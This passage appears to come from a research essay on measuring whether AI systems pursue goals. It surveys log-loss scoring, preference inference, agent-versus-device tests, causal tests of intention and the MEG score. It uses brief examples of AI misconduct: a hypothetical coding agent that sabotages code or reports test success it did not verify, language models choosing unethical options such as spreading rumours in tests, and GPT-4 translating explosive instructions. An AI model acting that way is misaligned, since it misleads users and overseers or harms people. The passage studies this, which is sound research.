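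Log loss also measures how briefly a series of actions can be recorded using a predictor's probabilities, because the most efficient code uses −log2(p) bits for an action with probability p. A lower log loss therefore means a shorter record. This is close to Dennett's idea that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) uses the link between log loss and code length to build a method for comparing theories, and one of its examples shows why goal-based predictors should allow for mistakes.

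In that example, 96 people played a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players cooperates or defects, and each person chose one of eight strategies. One theory held that people care partly about what would happen if the other player acted as they do. It allowed three of the eight strategies, and 55% of people chose one of them, compared with the 37.5% that three strategies picked at random would cover on average. But when Cueva turned the theory into a code, the record of their choices was about 7% longer than if all eight strategies had been treated as equally likely. Combining the same utility function with noisy-optimal choice made the record about 11% shorter.

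### A utility function for every policy

Fixing the goal in advance is essential because every policy is optimal for some utility function. For a deterministic policy, one can assign a utility of 1 to the action it picks in each situation and 0 to all others. For a random policy, one can give every outcome the same utility, so that no action is better than any other. Neither kind of function is useful for forecasting, because writing the first requires already knowing the policy, and the second favours no action. Dennett's lectern is a similar example, since one can say it wants to stay where it is only because that is where it stays.

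A utility function that merely rewards the actions seen so far makes no predictions about new situations, so held-out data that includes such situations reveals the flaw. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) instead defines the utility function over chosen variables in a causal model.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that choosing the simplest goal that fits an agent's behaviour is not enough to find the right one. They split an agent into a reward function, which is a utility function over situations and actions, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and biases. They also assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation could not help.

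Their first theorem is almost trivial. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. An observer who assumes nothing about the planner therefore learns nothing about the reward. Three decompositions of this kind work for every policy without randomness:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner ignores it and always produces the policy. The agent wants nothing.
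- The reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 otherwise, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The agent wants to do exactly what it does.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 otherwise, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. The agent dislikes everything it does.

Armstrong and Mindermann then measure the complexity of each pair of planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A program that outputs the simplest pair fitting the policy needs only a short addition, which applies the planner to the reward function, to output the policy itself. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three trivial pairs, so these are at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. By a similar argument, reversing the signs of both planner and reward gives a pair about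 as simple as the original but with the opposite goal.

Suppose a coding agent usually repairs code but sometimes breaks it. An observer could say that the agent wants working code and is careless, or that it wants broken code and is extremely bad at breaking it. Both accounts can imply the same policy, and they can be written as programs of almost equal length.

These results assume a programming language in which the extra lines are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, and argue informally, that the decomposition people would find reasonable is more complex than the trivial ones. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and a reasonable account of someone's preferences would have to include the strength of this effect for chocolate and for wine. This part of the argument concerns humans and may not carry over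 to language models.

Two accounts that imply the same policy get the same score on every possible test, so someone who only wants to forecast that policy does not need to know which is right. The difference would matter if the agent changed. If developers made the coding agent more competent without changing its goal, the careless repairer would break fewer programs and the bungling saboteur would break more. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they cannot get from observation alone. One such assumption, noisy-optimal choice with a positive β, rules out the saboteur without any evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it too strong for humans, whose mistakes are often systematic.

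### How much there was to predict

A loss of 0.722 bits per choice is hard to interpret without knowing how well any predictor could have done. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, propose a measure of how much of the predictable variation a theory captures:

completeness = (baseline's loss − theory's loss) / (baseline's loss − best possible loss)

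A theory that does no better than the baseline scores 0, and one that captures everything predictable from the available information scores 1. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the best possible loss using a table of predictions, with the best prediction for each situation fitted separately. This requires many observations of each situation.

They applied the measure to how people value lotteries, asking what sure payment a person would consider as good as a given lottery. Cumulative prospect theory, which lets people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, was 95% complete. Its average squared error was 67.38, but a better model could reduce this only slightly, because nearly all of it came from variation that no model could predict from the lottery's description. The best model they used of how people imitate random sequences, such as coin tosses, was only 24% complete.

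Completeness depends on which situations researchers test and what information they record about them. Researchers can easily collect many observations of one situation from a language model by running the same prompt hundreds of times. But if the predictor receives only a summary, such as whether a test failed and whether the user is in a hurry, the fair ceiling is a table with one entry for each summary. A goal that is nearly complete relative to the summaries could still be far from complete relative to the full prompts.

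A theory can also be complete because it is flexible enough to fit anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) checks for this by fitting theories to randomly generated behaviour. A theory that fits almost all of it is not restrictive. Restrictiveness is scored from 0, for a theory that can fit anything, to 1, for a theory that fits random behaviour no better than a simple baseline. A survey of such methods, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025), reports that a popular version of prospect theory scored only 0.28 for lotteries with two outcomes, so its high completeness on such lotteries is weaker evidence than it seems. A goal-based predictor that could adopt any utility function would score 0.

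A stricter test scores the theory without fitting it at all. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, took plausible parameter values from earlier studies and scored the resulting predictions on data that had not been used to choose them. Prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted to the data, and expected utility theory, in which people weigh outcomes by their true probabilities, kept 85%. Disappointment aversion kept only 3%, so nearly all its apparent success came from fitting. Forecasters could test a goal ascription in the same way, by taking β from earlier tests of similar models and measuring how much accuracy remains.

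### Charging for parameters

In an invented example comparing goals with tables, a coding agent repeatedly chooses between running the tests and reporting back at once. The goal-based predictor is based on the assumption that the agent wants a working program and therefore prefers to run the tests. It has one parameter, β, and once fitted it gives running the tests a probability of 0.8 every time.

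The rival predictor is a table of 16 equally common contexts, defined by four yes-or-no facts such as whether the user is in a hurry. In 14 of them the agent runs the tests 90% of the time, and in the other two it reports back 90% of the time. Overall it runs the tests in 80% of cases, which matches the goal-based prediction. The table gives a probability of 0.9 to the usual action in each context. Its average log loss is 0.469 bits per choice, compared with 0.722 for the goal-based predictor. If the table is the best possible predictor and fifty-fifty guessing is the baseline, the goal-based predictor is about 52% complete, meaning it achieves about 52% of the table's improvement over guessing.

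But the table has 16 fitted numbers, and some of its success on the fitting data may come from chance patterns. A common correction adds a penalty of half of log2(n) bits per parameter, where n is the number of choices, because n observations determine a parameter only to within roughly 1/√n, and writing a number to that precision takes about half of log2(n) bits. Cueva explains how this penalty, also used in the Bayesian information criterion, approximates the length of a complete description of the data.

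| Predictor and number of choices | Log loss | Charge for parameters | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 200 choices | 144.4 | 3.8 | 148 |
| Table, 200 choices | 93.8 | 61.2 | 155 |
| Goal, 1,000 choices | 721.9 | 5.0 | 727 |
| Table, 1,000 choices | 469.0 | 79.7 | 549 |

With this penalty, the goal scores better at 200 choices and the table scores better at 1,000. The switch comes at about 234 choices. The agent's behaviour doesn't change, but by then the forecaster has enough data to justify the table's extra detail. Scoring on held-out data makes a separate penalty less necessary, because a table with badly estimated entries predicts new choices less well anyway. The penalty is most useful when there is too little data to hold any back.

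Counting parameters is a crude way to measure flexibility, as Cueva shows with two theories of how people value lotteries. In one theory, the value people place on money isn't proportional to the amount, and in the other, they distort probabilities. Both have two parameters, but the second can fit many more patterns. In simulations where the first theory was true, criteria that count parameters picked it only 48% of the time, and cross-validation picked it 68% of the time. Cueva prefers to fit each theory to every data set the experiment could have produced, add up how well it fits each one, and use the logarithm of that sum as the penalty for flexibility. This method picked the right theory in 99% of simulations.

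The same formula changes the result for the coding agent. Each entry in the table describes only a sixteenth of the choices, so it adds less flexibility than a parameter that applies to all of them. At 200 choices, the table's penalty falls from 61 bits to about 38. Its total drops to 132 bits, below the goal's 149, so the table wins. The table now overtakes the goal at about 110 choices. Researchers who find that a goal narrowly beats a table should therefore check whether the result holds under a different penalty.

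In this example, though, a third predictor scores better than both. On this account, the agent wants a working program except in two named contexts, where it does the opposite. Specifying which two of the 16 contexts are exceptions takes about 7 bits. Including those bits and half of log2(n) for the single parameter, the total is about 105 bits at 200 choices and 481 at 1,000. A complexity penalty therefore counts against the exceptions that people add to rescue a goal ascription. Here the exceptions improve the fit by more than they add to the penalty, but if every context needed one, the goal would be no better than the table.

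### Changing the contexts

All these totals assume that later choices resemble earlier ones. Suppose the company moves the agent to new projects where none of the table's 16 contexts occurs. The table has to give each option a 50% probability, so it loses 1 bit per choice. If the agent still runs the tests 80% of the time, the goal-based predictor still loses an average of 0.722 bits per choice. Over 200 choices, the goal-based predictor loses 144 bits and the table loses 200, although the table did better on 1,000 choices in the old projects.

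The goal-based predictor could also do badly. Perhaps the agent ran the tests in the old projects because the instructions there mentioned them, and without such instructions it runs them only half the time. The predictor still gives running the tests a probability of 0.8, so it now loses an average of 1.32 bits per choice, which is worse than guessing fifty-fifty. Both explanations fit the agent's behaviour in the old projects, so held-out data from those projects can't distinguish them, but scoring under distribution shift can.

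Some evidence suggests that theories based on utility hold up better under such shifts, at least for people. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) fitted models of how people value lotteries to data from some groups and tested them on others. Flexible machine-learning methods usually did slightly better than the economic theories within a single group, but the theories were more reliable across groups. At the 95th percentile, prospect theory's error was 2.62 times the lowest error achievable in the new group, compared with 6.42 times for a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees.

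Most of that difference came from changes in the lotteries. When the groups valued the same lotteries, all the methods transferred about equally well. This suggests that giving a language model unfamiliar tasks is a stronger test of a claim about its goals than giving another model the original tasks.

Researchers can also look for the tasks most likely to expose a predictor's weaknesses. Liang describes an experiment that tested a simple theory of how people play games in this way. An algorithm learned to predict which games the theory would get wrong, and people then played new games that it had flagged. The theory predicted their choices badly, but the choices followed a pattern that a different theory explained better. A similar search could find tasks on which a goal-based predictor of a language model's behaviour is likely to fail.

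### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses a single probability to compare goals with rival accounts of a system's behaviour. The paper calls a description of a system a device if it maps inputs directly to outputs, and an agent if it explains the outputs by a goal that the system pursues. Any system can have both kinds of description, so the question is which kind better explains what the system did.

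One of their informal examples is a neural network from AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. This network can play well by reacting to the current position, without searching through future moves. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple.

The method starts by assembling many possible devices and many possible goals, each with a weight that reflects how plausible it is in advance. For each device, one calculates the probability it gives to the observed actions, and the weighted average of these probabilities is M_d. The same calculation for agents gives M_g. If agents and devices are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

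P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Averaging already penalizes complexity. If there are a million possible devices with equal weights, even the one that fits perfectly contributes only a millionth of its probability to M_d, a penalty of about 20 bits.

The agents in this method make mistakes in a simpler way than in noisy-optimal choice. In each situation, an agent takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks at random among the rest. Instead of estimating the error rate ε, Orseau and colleagues average over all values from 0 to 1, which gives an exact formula. Suppose there are A actions, exactly one of them is best at each step, and the system took the best one in k of T steps. Then

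P(actions | goal) = (1 / (A − 1))^(T − k) × 1 / ((T + 1) × C(T, k))

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T.

They tested the method in a grid world, a simple simulated maze where a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. Each of the four possible goals is to reach one of the balloons. A device reacts only to its context, which consists of what is directly in front of it and its own last action. There are six things that might be in front and four possible last actions, so there are 24 contexts.

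In each context, the device may have any probabilities for the four actions, and the method averages over all of them. This is equivalent to a simple rule for predicting each next action:

P(action) = (times the device has taken it in this context + 1) / (visits to this context + 4)

The rule gives each action a probability of 1/4 on the first visit to a context. On the second visit, it gives the action the device took the first time a probability of 2/5.

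Suppose the triangle takes ten steps, nine of which are the single best move towards the magenta balloon. The formula for that goal gives 1/3 × 1/(11 × 10), or 1/330. The goal has a weight of 1/4, so it contributes 1/1320 to M_g. The other three goals contribute little, so M_g is about 0.00076.

M_d depends on which contexts the same ten steps fall in and which actions are taken there. If the steps fall in five contexts, each visited twice with the same action both times, each context contributes a factor of 1/4 × 2/5 = 1/10. M_d is then 0.00001, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 0.99. If all ten steps repeat one action in a single context, M_d is 6/1716, or about 0.0035, and the probability of an agent falls to about 0.18.

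The triangle made as much progress towards the balloon in both cases. In the second case, "keep going in the same direction" explains its behaviour so well that adding a goal does not improve the explanation. So a few impressive successes are poor evidence for a goal if a simple habit would also have produced them.

Orseau and colleagues moved the triangle along several paths and calculated the log loss of both kinds of description. They used natural logarithms, so the losses are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

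| Path | Loss as device (nats) | Loss as agent (nats) | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Changing direction to a different balloon midway | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

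A system can waste nearly half its steps and still look like an agent, as it did on the slow route to the blue balloon. The balloon was hard to reach, so a device that reacted only to its surroundings would have been unlikely to reach it.

To handle the path that changed direction, Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, so switches become less likely over time. Without switching, the agent description had a loss of 92.1 nats, and the device description would have scored better. Switching makes the agent description more flexible, but each switch adds to the loss, so the description soon loses its advantage if the goal keeps changing. Tests on a language model that receives new instructions halfway through a task might need a similar allowance.

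For the random path, the method gave a probability of 0.92 that the triangle was a device, but a forecaster who gave each move a probability of 1/4 would have beaten both descriptions, losing only 138.6 nats. The posterior probability compares the descriptions only with each other, so it can be high even when both predict poorly. Anyone using this method should therefore also report how both descriptions compare with chance.

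The verdict also depends on which descriptions are on the list. When the triangle turned at each wall it met, the device description won. An observer might have said that the triangle wanted to avoid walls, but the only goals on the list were the four balloons. The devices were also limited, because they had no access to the triangle's position in the maze. A device with that information could store a complete route to a balloon.

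Orseau and colleagues also describe an ideal version that includes every possible computer program as a device, with shorter programs getting more weight. Some of those programs would calculate how to reach a goal, so an agent description could beat the devices by no more than the length of such a planning program, however long the observations continued. Giving less weight to slow programs would reduce this problem, but it might make everything look like an agent, because the method does not penalise agents for the computation they use in planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by giving complicated goals less weight, but there is no neutral way to decide how heavily to penalise slow programs or complicated goals.

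### From mazes to language models

These calculations are easy in a small maze, where a computer can work out the best move for each goal. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) point out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in such worlds. Xu and Rivera try a related ratio that might be easier to compute. It measures how much more likely a policy is to arise from choosing a random reward function and pursuing it well than from choosing a policy at random. They estimate the ratio by training a classifier on policies produced in each way.

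In simulated environments with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state. Policies that pursued a reward did this less often and kept more options open. Xu and Rivera then ran a similar experiment on Llama 2, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies with feedback on every token of an answer and others with feedback on a single random token. A classifier that read the models' internal activations could distinguish the two kinds, even when the models had trained on a different set of problems. This shows that the type of feedback affects the activations, which is far from showing that a language model pursues a goal.

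### Whether agents are a separate kind of system

A more basic objection is that such tests may have no difference in behaviour to find. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) describe a system's supposed beliefs and goal together, as an environment it believes it is in and where it hopes to succeed at least once. They prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal one in some environment of this kind.

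The proof in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor et al., 2025) works for any such policy. The system might believe that it has a 3/4 chance of success at every step as long as it follows the policy exactly, and that a single deviation will make success impossible from then on. A system that follows the policy is then certain to succeed eventually. One that might deviate after n steps could do so before its first success, because the chance of having had none by then is (1/4)^n, which is never zero, so every other policy is worse.

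The theorem also applies to a language model if the software always picks the most likely token. The model's outputs, like a clock's, are exactly what an ideally rational agent with some very strange beliefs would produce. So being optimal for some goal cannot distinguish agents from other systems. McGregor and colleagues say this calls into question whether Orseau and colleagues' approach can separate agents from non-agents even in principle.

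The objection defeats any definition of an agent as a system that behaves optimally for some goal and some beliefs. It is weaker against the calculation in *Agents and Devices*, which uses a short list of goals in a maze whose layout is known. The calculation gives informative answers because whoever chose the agents left out those with beliefs strange enough to make them behave exactly like a device. One could add such an agent for every possible device. If the list of agents contained only these copies, with the same weights as the devices, M_g would equal M_d and the probability of an agent would always be one half.

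That choice reflects a judgement about which goals and beliefs are plausible, much like the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say observers need. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not yet provide a way to tell which attributions are better than others. They also doubt that the strange beliefs in their proof would often help explain a real agent.

They suspect that the answer lies in bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited memory or computing power. For example, a driver wants to leave a motorway at the second exit but cannot remember whether any exits have gone by. The driver's best policy is to leave with probability one half at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. A random policy like this is never uniquely best for an agent without limits, but it is uniquely best for one with no memory. Knowing what a system can remember and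 compute may therefore narrow which goals it is reasonable to ascribe to it.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) claims more generally that whether a system has agency always depends on a frame of reference. Orseau and colleagues would largely agree, since they describe their probability as subjective and expect it to vary with the observer's knowledge and biases.

Such a verdict can still be useful, because once the forecaster has fixed the goals, the devices, their weights and the data, anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same answer. In the invented example, the goal of a working program scored 56 bits better than the table over 200 choices on new projects. Someone who thinks the agent has no goals can accept this figure, or propose a better table before the next 200 choices and see whether the advantage disappears.

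## Measuring goal-directedness with causal models

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly is optimal for stopping the water, so a record of its behaviour would match that goal perfectly. But the rock is not an agent, because if someone widened the pipe, it would stay the same size and the water would flow past it.

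A record of a system's past behaviour may not show what it would do in different circumstances. Researchers have to run experiments to find out, and they can use causal models to determine which experiments they need.

### Changing the effects of actions

A causal model consists of variables, arrows showing which variables directly affect which others, and a rule for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes. An intervention replaces one of these rules and leaves the rest unchanged. This differs from observing a variable. Someone who sees a mouse to the right of its starting point can infer that it probably chose to go right, but they can infer nothing about its choice if they have just put it there themselves.

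In the main example in *Discovering Agents*, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The ground is icy, so with probability 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right.

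Kenton and colleagues add a second layer to this model, with one mechanism variable for each ordinary variable. The mechanism is 0.9 for the cheese, 0.75 for the mouse's position, and the mouse's policy for its choice. Moving the cheese in a single trial, without warning, changes an ordinary variable, so the mouse can't adapt. Putting the cheese mostly on the left in every trial changes a mechanism, and a mouse that learns from earlier trials should start going left. It should also go left if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. If the experimenter makes both changes, the mouse should go right again.

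The detection procedure varies one mechanism at a time while holding the others fixed, and draws an arrow to the policy from each mechanism that changes it. Here, the cheese and the ice each have an arrow to the policy. Two further checks determine what the mouse wants. First, the experimenter makes finding cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that wants cheese then stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. Second, the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. A mouse that wants cheese should then stop adjusting to where the cheese is, because its choice no longer matters. If its policy still changed, that would need another explanation.

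Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals, but only under strong assumptions. The experimenter must be able to make any variable follow any rule, and the system must learn of each change and respond optimally. Under weaker conditions, the procedure can identify agents that don't exist. It also merges a human and a robot into one agent if they share a utility function. The result depends on which variables the model includes. If the model left out the cheese, the procedure would identify being on the right as the mouse's goal.

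*Discovering Agents* applies the procedure to AI designs by reasoning, without running experiments. For example, other researchers had proposed that a content recommendation system should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would have no reason to change those opinions. But developers would probably build that model from records of how users reacted to earlier recommendations. If recommendations began to affect people's opinions differently, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the policy the system learned. By the paper's definition, the system would therefore be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way after all.

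Whether something counts as an agent also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If a heater started cooling the room, an existing thermostat would go on switching it as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about programs trained by reward, because the training process adapts to changes in the world but the finished policy usually doesn't.

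Language models are a harder case because their weights are fixed after training, but they can still adapt to what they read in a prompt. Suppose a coding agent reads that a bug in the test system makes every test pass. If it had been running the tests to find out whether its fix worked, it should now look for another way to check. If it runs them anyway and reports success, habit is the better explanation.

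### Guaranteeing the outcome

Another kind of experiment makes an action unnecessary for producing an outcome. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intended an outcome if a different action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been certain to produce the same outcome.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose he values the money at 100 and the trouble of setting the fire at −20. Burning the garage is then worth 80 to him, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, leaving it alone would be worth 100 and he would not burn it, so he intended to get the money. He would still burn it if something else were going to destroy Alice's car, because leaving the garage alone would still be worth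 0, so destroying the car was an unintended side effect.

An agent may also have several reasons for an action. Someone might give to charity to help people, impress friends and pay less tax. Guaranteeing one of these benefits might not stop the donation, so the full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would stop it.

Because observers cannot see how much each action is worth to an AI system, Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of the test, which fixes the outcome and checks whether the policy changes. They prove that the two versions give the same result for an agent that responds optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. A change in behaviour is weaker evidence of a system's intentions the less the system resembles such an agent.

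Earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin, illustrate the behavioural version. During training, one agent always found the coin at the far right of the level, so the goals of getting the coin and reaching the end would have predicted the same behaviour. When researchers later put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its running. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin in front of it instead of heading for the end, so by this test it did intend to get the coin.

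Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4 by editing its prompts. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the researchers added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user medical help. In another exchange, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting, so a mention of just any fruit wasn't enough to stop it.

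These were single exchanges, and the banana game's prompt included the goal. A next-token account could also predict the changes, since advice to someone who is waiting for an ambulance usually differs from advice to someone who hasn't called one.

One exchange shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it and named the explosive in English. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, the name may have led GPT-4 to give more weight to avoiding harm relative to being helpful. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive. Any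 test that edits prompts carries this risk. In addition, a model that doubts the guarantee may not change its behaviour even if it did intend the outcome.

Later in 2024, Ward, Yang and colleagues turned the test into multiple-choice questions in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*. A model might advise a user with a headache to take a painkiller. The model was then told the user had already taken one, and it passed if it suggested something else helpful. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Sonnet, and the largest Llama and Mistral models scored almost perfectly, while the smallest models did worst. However, a simple rule of suggesting any sensible remedy the user hasn't tried would do equally well. GPT-4 also wrote the questions, which makes its score harder to trust.

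A second set of questions offered unethical ways to reach a goal set by the prompt, such as spreading rumours about a superior to get that person's job. In a variant, other suitable jobs were available. No model consistently chose the unethical option only when the goal required it. Two of the smaller Llama chat models usually chose it in both versions, so by this test they did not intend the option's result. That seems right as a claim about their reasons, but the rumours would harm the superior either way. Developers have since replaced all the models in these experiments with much more capable ones.

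### A score for how well a goal predicts

The tests above give yes-or-no answers. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* builds on *Discovering Agents* but defines a graded score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better than chance one can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a given utility function. It works in an ordinary causal model, without mechanism variables. The researchers regard this as an advantage because the same situation can be modelled with or without such variables, and the procedure in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent only if they are included.

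The paper's first example is a simpler case of the mouse, without ice. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, the mouse can tell which, and it moves either towards the cheese or away from it. The causal model has three variables: where the cheese is, how the mouse moves and whether it gets the cheese. The hypothesis is that the mouse chooses its movement to maximise a utility that is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

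This hypothesis makes no forecast until it includes how competent the mouse is. The method therefore considers every average utility that some policy could achieve and, for each one, takes the most random policy that achieves it. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and choosing the policy with maximum entropy avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its level of success. For a single decision, the resulting policies are exactly those of noisy-optimal choice, with a different β for each level of success. MEG is the score of whichever policy in this family predicts best:

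MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [log P_β(action) − log(1 / number of options)]

The sum runs over the system's decisions, and the average is over the situations it meets and the actions it takes in them.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. With utilities of 1 and −1, its average utility is 0.6. The best prediction assigns probability 0.8 to moving towards the cheese, which requires exp(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The average log probability of what the mouse does is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best prediction is certain and correct, so MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats.

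MEG measures how much the goal reduces log loss compared with guessing. But the method fits β to the same behaviour it scores, so with few observations it slightly overstates how well the goal predicts that behaviour. Scoring on held-out trials would remove this bias.

The paper proves that multiplying the utilities by any number except zero, or adding a constant to them, leaves MEG unchanged, because β adjusts to compensate. If β were fixed at 1, the perfect mouse would seem more goal-directed with utilities of 2 and −2, since the average log probability would rise from −0.13 to −0.018. Because the multiplier can be negative, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that reaches it 80% of the time. The researchers accept this because MEG measures how unlikely a result is to have come about by accident, but they mention that one could give a mouse that avoids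 the cheese a negative score.

MEG is never below zero, and it is zero for a policy that acts completely at random. Its maximum is the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options. A policy reaches this maximum if it is the only best or the only worst policy for the utility function. The maximum is 0.69 for one choice between two options but 13.9 for ten choices among four options each, so raw scores from tasks of different lengths are not comparable.

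If a system's decisions cannot affect the utility, MEG is also zero. Every policy then achieves the same utility, and the most random one chooses purely by chance. A mouse that happens to run about on sunny days therefore does not count as pursuing sunshine.

Another theorem implies that if a coding agent can affect the user's satisfaction only through the state of the program, its MEG for the program's state, allowing for any utility function over program states, is at least as high as its MEG for the user's satisfaction. Testers can therefore look for evidence of a distant goal in nearer outcomes. But a high MEG for the program's state does not show whether the program is the agent's final aim or a means to something else. The extra checks in *Discovering Agents* can sometimes distinguish the two.

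### Computing the score

Calculating MEG for a longer task requires forecasts of a whole series of decisions. The paper does this for Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Starting from the last step and working backwards, the algorithm gives each action a "soft" value, Q:

Q_t(action) = expected value of [U_t + (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × Q_{t+1}(next action))]

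U_t is the utility received at step t, and the sum runs over the actions available at the next step. When β is large and positive, the term after U_t is close to the value of the best next action, while a smaller β allows for less reliable choices later on. The forecast probability of each action is proportional to exp(β × Q_t).

To find the best β, the algorithm starts with a guess and compares the average utility of the forecast policy with that of the real one. It raises β if the real policy's average is higher and reduces β if it is lower. For the 80% mouse, β = 0 predicts random movement and an average utility of 0, compared with the real policy's 0.6, so β rises. β stops rising at ln 2, where the two averages match. The accuracy of the forecasts has only one peak as β varies, so the algorithm can't settle on the wrong value. For a perfect mouse, β keeps rising and the score approaches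 0.69 without reaching it.

Testers often don't know which utility function to try. In that case, MEG is the highest score that any function in a chosen set achieves. If the set contains every utility function over getting the cheese, testers need to consider only three: wanting the cheese, wanting to avoid it, and not caring. For larger problems, a neural network represents the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network and β together. This search can get stuck before it finds the best function, so its result is a lower bound on MEG.

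The researchers tested both algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row, and the wind pushes the agent up one square with probability 0.3. It gets a reward of 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

In the first experiment, the agent followed the best policy but sometimes acted at random. When it acted at random 10% of the time, MEG was 2.4 nats for the environment's own reward and 26.1 nats for the best utility function the search found. At 50%, these scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9 nats, and at 90% both were close to zero.

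The difference between 2.4 and 26.1 is surprising, since the agent was mostly pursuing the environment's reward. It probably arises because noisy-optimal choice predicts that mistakes will be rarer when they lose more reward, whereas an agent acting at random is just as likely to make a mistake near the cliff as elsewhere. β has to be low to account for the agent's falls, which makes its good moves hard to predict. The error model in *Agents and Devices* ignores how much reward a mistake loses, so it would probably suit this agent better. A low score can therefore result from a wrong assumption about the agent's errors, even if the supposed goal was right.

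The second experiment used perfect policies and made the task easier by enlarging the goal region:

| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the true reward (nats) | MEG for the best utility function found (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When a goal is easy to reach, many policies do well at it, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. This explains most of the fall in the middle column, although the score rises slightly with four squares. In the last column, the scores stay high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the true reward does. MEG can therefore give a higher score to a narrower goal than the one developers used to produce the behaviour. In the first row, the search's score is worse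 than the true reward's, which suggests that the search did get stuck.

### What stands in the way with language models

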